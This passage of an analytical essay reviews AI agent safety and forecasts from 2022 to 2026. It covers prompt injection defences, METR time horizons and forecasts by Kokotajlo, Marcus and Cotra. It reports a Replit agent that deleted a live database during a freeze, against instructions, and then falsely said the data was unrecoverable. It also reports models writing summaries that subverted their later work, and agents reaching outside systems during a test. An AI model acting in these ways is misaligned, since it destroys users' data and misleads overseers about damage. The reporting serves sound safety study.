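Developers can also restrict an agent in ways that don't depend on the user's attention. David C recommended safeguards in ordinary software and endorsed the rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under that rule, an agent that had just read a stranger's email could not send one in its user's name. The rule would have prevented the false resignation, but it would also prevent the agent from answering a stranger's email by itself.

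Anthropic tried to restore some of this autonomy in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that a separate classifier model now compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Users no longer have to approve every action, although they can choose to. This is the "more AI" approach that Willison had rejected, and Anthropic's results are the best evidence against his view.

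In November 2025, about 8% of the attacks in one of Anthropic's tests succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and 1.4% succeeded when the company's newest safeguards were in place. Anthropic still called a rate of about 1% a "meaningful risk". In 2026 it built a harder test from attacks by professional testers. Opus 4.5, with the November 2025 safeguards, failed against 16.7% of the attacks that reached it. The newer Claude Opus 5 failed against 3.8% without safeguards and none with the new safeguards.

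The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on who writes the attacks. The rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 1.4% to 16.7% when the attacks improved, although Anthropic had also changed some settings and its grading method. The zero for Opus 5 could rise in the same way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent would meet, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes in 129 about one time in twenty. Real attackers also don't choose at random, and Anthropic calls prompt injection a "moving target". The 2026 results weaken Willison's claim that additional models are the wrong approach, but they do not provide the guarantee he asked for.

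Adept promised staged deployment, which is how Anthropic released its Chrome extension, moving from a small pilot to one group of subscribers in November 2025 and to all paying customers in 2026. Large-scale human feedback turned out to be less relevant to the danger of hostile text, because people who rate an agent's ordinary work show what users like but rarely write what a determined attacker would. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on attacks instead.

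### The deleted database

One well-documented accident in 2025 involved no attacker. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze on changes and against explicit instructions to wait for human approval. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself.

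Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, which began on 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the main fact two days later in a post reprinted by NDTV, writing that the agent had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The agent's explanation that it had panicked is much weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible reason for an action afterwards whether or not that reason actually caused it. Vanlightly describes another case from a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

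The agent made changes despite an instruction not to, and evidently nothing else in the system prevented it. Replit's remedies included automatically separating development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Both follow the principle that Yao and colleagues had applied to Wikipedia and WebShop, which is to make harmful actions unavailable to the agent. Their general warning came true, and their precaution would probably have prevented this accident.

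Marcus's warning about robots that misread an order does not quite fit the case. Nobody has suggested that Lemkin's instruction was ambiguous.

### Harms that nobody described

The 2022 sources did not foresee that an agent's false report could make an accident worse. Lemkin might have given up on his data if he had believed the agent's report, and he told Fortune that he would challenge such a report in future. In 2023 experiments, Auto-GPT had already reported work it never did, but those errors mostly wasted time. An agent with access to real systems may be the user's main source of information about the damage it has done.

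The 2022 sources also assumed that hostile text would come from a person. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison highlights a case that OpenAI reported in 2026. Long-running agents summarize their history when they run out of context space, and OpenAI found that some models in training had written summaries that subverted their own later work. A filter on web pages would not catch these summaries, because the models write them themselves.

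In August 2026 OpenAI and METR each reported on an incident in which OpenAI's own agents reached an outside company's systems during a test. None of the 2022 sources described such an incident, though Adept's phrase about models "misaligned with user preferences" and Clark's remark about the kind of AI that worried safety researchers are both broad enough to cover it.

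## Forecasts of how fast agents would improve

Most of the warnings made in 2022 had no dates, and Adept's "a few years" was vague. Several other people named a year or gave a probability. They made their forecasts between August 2021, four months before WebGPT, and November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT.

### McDonnell's "next few months"

John McDonnell, a former director of machine learning at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, saw ReAct and ACT-1 as signs of what was coming. On 16 November 2022, he predicted in *The Near Future of AI is Action-Driven* (McDonnell, 2022) that a language model able to choose actions would "look a lot like AGI" (artificial general intelligence, software as broadly capable as a person). In the copy of the essay on the South Park Commons blog, he wrote, "This is not 10 year tech." He thought it might already be possible with existing tools, and he expected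 "increasingly surprising and useful applications" over the next few months.

His example was a customer-service agent for a meal-kit company that lets customers cancel orders up to three days before shipping. When a customer wants to cancel, the agent looks up the policy and the shipping date, 3 December, then runs a line of Python to count the days left. Only two remain, so it passes the case to a person and tells the customer.

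McDonnell made up this run, and it contains a mistake. The Python line counts only whole days until midnight at the start of 3 December, so it returns 2 throughout 30 November. But 30 November is three calendar days before shipping, and the customer could still have cancelled under an ordinary reading of the policy. Every thought in the run looks sensible, so someone checking it would probably miss the problem.

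The forecast about the next few months was wrong, because people were not relying on such agents by about the middle of 2023. Auto-GPT was available by then, but it was not reliable enough. "Not 10 year tech" was more accurate, since coding agents were doing useful work within three years. McDonnell doubted that GPT-3 would handle his example consistently, called training "the hard part", and suspected that the best results would come from reinforcement learning against a measurable goal. He was right about reinforcement learning but greatly underestimated how long it would take.

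### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

On 6 August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year account of the future in which he wrote each entry as if the previous ones had come true. He used the word "bureaucracies" for programs that link many calls to a language model. One example was an assistant that, when told "Buy me a USB stick", compares prices and places the order. He warned readers that he had made up much of the detail and expected reality to diverge from his account quickly.

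| Year | What Kokotajlo wrote about agents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The first ones appear but "aren't really that useful yet" | SayCan, ReAct and ACT-1 remained demonstrations or research |
| 2023 | "The hype is insane now", though most apps don't work | Auto-GPT and BabyAGI |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves but get "distracted" | Prompted agents still broke easily |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer and train whole systems by reinforcement learning | Coding agents built on such training entered ordinary work |
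| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | Coding assistants had arrived a year earlier |

Some of these entries were hard to get wrong. Kokotajlo wrote in the 2024 entry that, for most tasks, nobody could yet get an agent to perform acceptably all the time, which was also true in 2023 and 2025. The order of events he predicted is more impressive, because few people were discussing language models as agents in August 2021.

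The entry for 2022 also included predictions about the models themselves, which were less accurate. A forum commenter who graded it credited him with predicting the "bureaucracies" but pointed out that GPT-3 was not obsolete. A version of it was still the best model developers could pay to use. The predicted giant models trained on images and video as well as text had not appeared either.

Kokotajlo's one clearly defined milestone for 2025 was an AI that could play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts. He thought this would require a very large model, trained by reinforcement learning as part of an agent. Meta's Cicero reached the milestone in 2022, three years early, by combining many smaller models in a specialised system. Because this happened without the general advance he expected, it is weak evidence of whether agents were ahead of his schedule.

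Kokotajlo assessed his own forecasts in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had expected developers to train agents on games, but they built practice environments out of mathematics, coding and web research. He also thought he had largely been wrong about AI propaganda, and said he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He told Collier that he had predicted good agents for 2025, with their own computers and the ability to browse the web by themselves, but his essay puts working assistants in 2026. That date was a year too late for programming, and for general office work it could not yet be judged at the end of 2025.

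### Marcus's tests for 2029

In late May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus (2022), in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in that year. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of them. Two concern agents:

- "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen"
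- "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description or by talking to a user who is not an expert, without just joining up existing libraries

The other three were to explain what is happening in a film, answer questions about a novel, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa (2022) and several others matched the stake. Within a week it had reached $500,000, and Musk had not replied.

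In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to pass the three tests. The requirement fits the word "general", and he may have thought it obvious from the start, but it makes the bet much harder for him to lose because a kitchen robot and a coding agent built by different companies would no longer count together.

All five tests stay open until 2029. Black and colleagues' housework robot was still a proof of concept at the end of 2025. A robot cook would need the same ability to find and handle things in an unfamiliar kitchen, and would also have to deal with heat, knives and timing and have some idea of when food is done.

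Agents came closer to passing the coding test. Most of the repairs in SWE-bench run to a few dozen lines, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent can write a 10,000-line program. Early in 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, described agents completing very large programming jobs with only moderately sophisticated scaffolds when software could easily check the result. The user in Marcus's test is not an expert and may have no such check, so the agent would also have to work out what that person wanted.

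"Bug-free" is the hardest part of the wording. If bugs fall at random at a rate of *b* per line, the chance that a program of *N* lines has none is about

e^(−*bN*)

At an average of one bug per 10,000 lines, 37% of 10,000-line programs would be bug-free. To write a bug-free program of that length nine times out of ten, a programmer could average only one bug in about 95,000 lines, a standard few humans would meet. Marcus had defined AGI as having "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", so his test, read strictly, is harder to meet than his definition. A fair judge in 2029 would probably have to accept code as sound as a good professional's.

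Marcus repeated the coding test word for word in a later list of tasks. He also made a bet at 10:1 odds with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They took the criteria from two of Marcus's essays.

### Cotra's probabilities

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative AI", meaning AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution, would arrive. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2021), she said she took this to mean economic growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. In August 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her 2020 report had put the 50% date ten years later.

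Two of her reasons bear on agents. She had come to think that AI would transform the world soon after it could automate most of the research that improves AI, which is easier than automating science in general. She had also stopped assuming that such a system would need to practise learning new skills that each take hours to master. She thought coding models trained on short tasks might be enough.

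Growth had not sped up tenfold by the end of 2025, but nothing that happened by then could refute a 15% chance that it would by 2030. Her lower threshold was also still some way off. In January 2026 she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that if an AI company fired all its technical staff and left the research to AI, progress "would basically grind to a halt". She gave a 10% chance that this would change by the end of the year.

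In 2022, Cotra also told a reader she was surprised not to have yet seen assistants that wrote emails and did simple shopping, or coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex of the time. Such coding assistants came in 2025. Shopping assistants came too, but they usually asked the user to confirm each purchase.

Cotra's method is easier to check than her dates. Her 2020 report estimated how much computation a transformative model would need and how fast developers were approaching it. The pace depends on effective compute, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, compares her figures with later estimates from Epoch AI, a group that tracks such trends. Cotra assumed effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, while Epoch estimated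 10.7 times. Most of the difference is because better methods cut the computation needed for a given result much faster than she expected. A millionfold increase takes about eleven years at her rate and six at Epoch's.

Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model and relied mainly on one study of image recognition. When John Crox, who graded Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, put Epoch's numbers into it, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. One weak estimate could therefore shift the answer by more than a decade, but the rest of the model could also be wrong, so this doesn't show that AGI will arrive in 2030.

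### A tournament scored three years later

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a few weeks after ReAct appeared. The short-term questions on AI asked about benchmarks and other signs of progress, so the forecasts show what people expected of the models underlying agents.

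By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These also covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers reported no real difference in accuracy between the two groups across all the answered questions.

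AI seems to have been an exception. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference whose summary of the tournament is machine-written, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that then occurred, and experts had assigned 24.6%. If these figures are accurate, both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who had the best general records, underestimated it more. The misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, though, because a single cause, faster improvement in language models, would have made a forecaster wrong about several benchmarks at once.

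### Measuring agents by the length of a task

Cotra's report had also asked how long a task a model must be able to carry through, with answers ranging from seconds to years. METR's time horizon made that something researchers could measure. METR's staff collect tasks in software and machine-learning engineering, time skilled people on them, and have a model attempt each one repeatedly. They then fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time *t*:

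P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since an agent may finish in minutes what takes a person hours. The person in the comparison is skilled but new to the project, so an engineer who knows the code well might need much less time.

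These three results come from METR's table of January 2026:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every 5.5 months between the first two models and every 3.7 months between the last two. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5 and none to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 256 minutes and the doubling time in 2025 about 4.3 months. The trend holds after the correction, but the exact minutes are uncertain. Two weeks before the January table, METR's published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, half an hour less than the figure in the table.

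The 50% threshold matters more than the correction. METR's original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, correspond to β of about 1. On that curve, the model would reach 90% success only on tasks that take a person about six and a half minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 36 seconds. The 36-second figure extrapolates far beyond what METR's data can support, but a customer who needs an agent to be right almost every time should expect it to handle only tasks much shorter than an hour.

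### Whether agents had disappointed by the end of 2025

Opinion about the pace of AI swung widely during 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 led many people to expect AGI soon. In the second half of the year, the same people pushed their forecasts later, in many cases beyond the dates they had expected before those models appeared.

There was good reason to be disappointed in agents. Amazon wrote in December that most agents "only work sometimes", and METR's early-2025 trial had found that experienced developers were slower with AI. People who wanted to hand over a job and stop thinking about it had little reason to be impressed.

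The time horizon suggested the opposite. Redwood Research put the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months, against about seven months in METR's earlier measurements. Other measures disagreed with one another:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| METR's 80% horizon | the pace in the scenario *AI 2027* | 1.04 times that pace |
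| AI companies' combined annualised revenue, December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion |

The first three rows come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid progress that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. The 88% forecast comes from a separate survey.

The shortfall on SWE-bench is less meaningful than it seems, because the benchmark's faulty problems put 88% out of reach without luck or remembered answers. The mid-year miss is harder to excuse, because 74.5% was well below the practical limit of about 84%.

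In December 2024, Cotra forecast that revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would almost quadruple from $4.5 billion. A friend later told her that the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. The same growth from that figure would have given $24 billion, which was still too low, but by much less. Revenue also includes chatbot subscriptions, so it is only loose evidence about agents.

Whether agents beat the forecasts also depends on when the forecasts were made. The tournament's participants in 2022 underestimated AI progress, as did Cotra in 2020 when she estimated how fast training methods would improve. By the end of 2024 many forecasters had raised their expectations, some of them too far. Cotra overestimated progress in 2025 on almost every benchmark she had forecast. The agents of December 2025 could therefore be called ahead of expectations from 2022 but behind the most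 optimistic forecasts of early 2025.

A model can also look very different depending on whether it is judged on one long task or a day's work. Suppose a user gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten separate programming tasks in a day, each of which would take a person five minutes. On METR's curve, each task succeeds 92% of the time, and all ten succeed 44% of the time. On most days at least one task fails, and the user has to check all ten to find it. A later model with a time horizon five times as long and a curve of the same shape would get all ten right 85% of the time. That is a large gain, but at least one task would still fail about one day in six or seven, so the user would still need to check.

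The calculation assumes that the later model's curve has the same shape. If agents improved mainly on long tasks, their 50% horizon would grow but they would be little more reliable on short ones. The third row of the table, which uses the 80% horizon, suggests that reliability did improve in 2025. METR's tasks come from software and machine learning, where coding agents were strongest, so agents working through a browser may not have improved at the same pace.

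Extrapolating from these trends is risky too. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years if its 80% horizon doubled every 170 days, which would take between eight and nine doublings. If the horizon doubled every three and a half months, it would take two and a half years. Redwood's analysis allows for errors in both directions, because growth in computing power may slow down and horizons may begin to lengthen faster as models become more general.

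Forecasters moved back towards expecting fast progress in early 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. A month later, having joined METR, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software "already feel much too conservative". In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

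Cotra's January forecasts for agents outside programming were more modest. She thought that by the end of 2026 an AI would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and cake. She did not expect it to manage a wedding for 100.
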